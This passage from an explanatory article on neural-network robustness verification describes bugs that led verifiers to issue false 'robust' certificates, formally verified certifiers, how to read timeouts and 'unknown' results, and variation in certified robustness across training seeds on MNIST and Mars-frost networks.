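These problems can't reveal false "robust" verdicts, because "robust" is always the right answer. Troxell and colleagues therefore also tested balls larger than the exact radius, and found a bug in a popular verifier. To prove that an input labelled cat is robust, a verifier has to show that neither dog nor fox can score higher than cat anywhere in the ball. Part of this verifier's code checked the other labels in turn but returned only the last result. If dog could score higher than cat and fox could not, checking dog first and fox second gave the verdict "robust".

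The developers have since fixed the bug. The paper withholds the verifier's name for blind review, so users can't tell from the paper whether an older version of their tool has the bug. They can test for it by running the tool on an input known to be non-robust, with the rival classes in a different order. Changing the order should never change the verdict.

### Evidence for a "robust" verdict

A verifier could record its proof in a log for a separate, much simpler program to check. For branch and bound, the log would list the cases and the numbers needed to recompute a positive lower bound for each. In the earlier example with margin h on the ball from −2 to 2, the log would list the cases s ≥ 0 and s ≤ 0, with lower bounds of 1.5 and 0.5. The checker would only have to confirm these bounds and that the cases cover the whole ball. Ladner and colleagues call requiring such proofs a long-term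 goal, so the competition doesn't yet demand them.

Developers can also prove that the verifier's code is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did this for the Lipschitz test in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*. They had found three flaws in the program that Leino and colleagues published for the same test.

The first flaw made the program calculate Lipschitz constants that were far too small when a network had small weights. Tobler and colleagues took a normally trained MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer while doubling those in the last. This leaves the product of the layers' norms unchanged, but the program's constants shrank. It then reported that 98.42 per cent of the test images were both correctly classified and robust at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples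 within that radius for 8,682 of these images. Even without these examples, the percentage was suspiciously high, since Leino and colleagues reached only 63 per cent at this radius with a network trained for robustness.

The second flaw made the program certify any output whose logits were all equal, at every radius. An input that produces such an output is on the decision boundary, so its robustness radius is zero. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues confirmed on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The third flaw was a rounding error that produced Lipschitz constants of exactly zero for networks with tiny weights.

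The program also estimated matrix norms by power iteration, which can return a value below the true norm. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with a slower method that always gives an upper limit. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with tools that check proofs about the code, and used exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They proved that if the certifier accepts a list of logits at some radius, the network is robust at that radius around every input that produces exactly those logits. This proof is about the network in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't cover rounding in the deployed program. Murray's false certificates came from a certifier of this kind.

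If there is no proof log or verified program, attacking each certified ball is a useful test. A successful attack refutes the certificate, as it did for the 8,682 images, but a failed attack adds little support. Agreement between verifiers is better evidence if they work independently. For example, α,β-CROWN and a simpler tool in the 2026 competition use the same library to calculate bounds, so a bug in that library could affect both.

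How much a verdict guarantees also depends on the method that produced it. NNV normally encloses all possible outputs, but for larger networks it can switch to a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

### Unknown results and timeouts

An "unknown" verdict or a timeout doesn't show whether an adversarial example exists. In the VeriStress-GT experiment, the five verifiers together produced 166 such results, all on inputs labelled robust. Another 186 runs ended in an error or involved an unsupported type of network. The competition's scores don't distinguish between a timeout, an "unknown" and a crash, but a user should find out which occurred, because more time may resolve a timeout but won't help with an unsupported layer.

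Another verifier may also succeed where the first one failed. On the exact-radius problems, NeuralSAT solved 27 of 31, nnenum solved 24, and the other three solved 19 each. On the 14 problems built from paired units with inputs such as t and 0.2 − t, PyRAT solved all of them and α,β-CROWN solved 13, but NeuralSAT solved only 6, Marabou 2, and nnenum none.

To help explain timeouts, Troxell and colleagues measure five properties of each problem: the smallest margin in a sample of inputs, how far the interval bound falls below it, the share of unstable units, the variety of gradients in the ball, and the number of input values that strongly affect the margin. In 16 hard MNIST problems, the interval bound fell below the sampled margin by at least 200,000 times that margin, which suggests tighter bounds would help. In some hard problems with convolutional networks, the margin depended on more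 than 1,000 input values, so splitting the ball along a few of them would probably not help much. These measurements can help a user choose what to try next, but they can't replace a verdict from the verifier.

### Differences between training runs

A "robust" verdict applies to one set of weights. Le and Cao found large variation at radius 0.007 between ten MNIST networks with different random seeds, and this variation also appeared at nearby radii.

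| L-infinity radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

Part of this variation may come from how difficult each network is to verify, because an image that times out counts as uncertified.

Le and Cao repeated the experiment with networks that detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. The standard deviation was 11.8 points at one radius and between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the other five. They compared these figures with the largest gains reported in 11 papers on improving certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals. The comparison is only suggestive, because the papers used other networks and training methods, and Le and Cao used the radius with the largest variation for each dataset. Still, a gain of a few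 points from a single training run could easily be due to chance.

Choosing the seed with the best result doesn't always help on new images. Le and Cao split the 100 test images into two halves and counted the certified images in each half for each network. For MNIST, the correlation between the two counts was above 0.96 at every radius, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars images, it was as low as 0.31. A network chosen for its high certified share therefore needs a second test on images not used to choose it. Anyone who retrains a network, even with the same data and settings, also has to run the verifier again.
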